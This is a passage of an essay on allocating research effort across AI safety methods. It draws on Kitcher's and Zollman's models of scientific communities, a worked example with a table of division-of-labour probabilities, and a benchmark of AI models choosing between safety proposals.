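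AI is much less reliable at choosing which larger project to fund. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it. For now, it makes sense to let AI run the trials that a good benchmark can score, and to have people choose among projects that are too long or too vague to score that way.

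### How much effort neglected methods deserve

Even a perfect trial wouldn't settle how many people should work on each method. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that the best choice for a research community can differ from the best choice for each member. If everyone joins the most promising approach, the last few people to join add very little and might have done more good on a less promising one.

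As an invented example, suppose that at most one of two methods can work. The leading method has a 60% chance of working and the neglected method 20%. If $m$ people work on a method that can succeed, they find the solution with probability $1 - e^{-m/10}$. With 50 researchers, the community's chances of finding the solution are as follows.

| On the leading method | On the neglected method | Chance of success |
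|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 60% |
| 42 | 8 | 70% |
| 30 | 20 | 74% |

The best division puts 20 people on a method that is only a third as likely to work as the other. The middle row shows the division that results if researchers care only about credit and share it equally with everyone on the successful method. Some then join the smaller team because they would share the credit with fewer people. Kitcher similarly argued that ambition can give a community a better division of labour than a pure concern for truth would.

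The result depends heavily on how quickly extra people become less useful. If there were only ten researchers in the example, all of them should work on the leading method. The same would be true of 50 researchers if each method could absorb five times as many people before returns diminished. Post-training on feedback has over 500 full-time staff, while several other safety methods have a few dozen, so diminishing returns are a good argument for moving some people to other methods. But a method with almost no chance of working is a poor choice however few people work on it.

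*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Kevin Zollman, 2010) models how a community can abandon the better method too soon. Scientists in the model repeatedly choose between two methods, observe how often each succeeds, and share their results with some of the others. Communities in which everyone shares results with everyone else agree sooner but settle on the worse method more often, because an unlucky early result reaches everyone at once and nobody tests the better method again.

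Suppose the established method is known to succeed half the time and a new one succeeds 55% of the time. In a trial of ten runs, the new method has a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If the whole field acts on the first such trial, it has the same chance of giving up the better method. If five groups each run their own trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five get such a bad result is about one in 800.

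*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's result holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Limited communication helped when the problem was hard, meaning there were few scientists, little data in each round and only a small difference between the methods. On easier problems, communities that shared everything were about as accurate and reached agreement faster.

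Research on a neglected safety method often resembles the hard case, with few researchers and noisy results. Sharing has large benefits, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' forum in a test on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 23% to 17%, although this was a single run. In the ARC contest, sharing led to both copying and improvement. After 504aldo published the code, one reader counted 13 identical copies among the entries, while another entrant used the write-up to find a change that cut the score by 3.5%.

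Secrecy is a poor way to preserve diversity, so a funder would do better to publish every result and keep funding some of the work after a first bad one. It could pay for short trials of many methods, then support two or three independent teams on each of the few that meet the threshold, for long enough to try several implementations and budgets. Each grant should have an end date and a standard for renewal. Zollman also found that diversity can last too long, so that some members of a community keep working on the worse method after the evidence has become clear.
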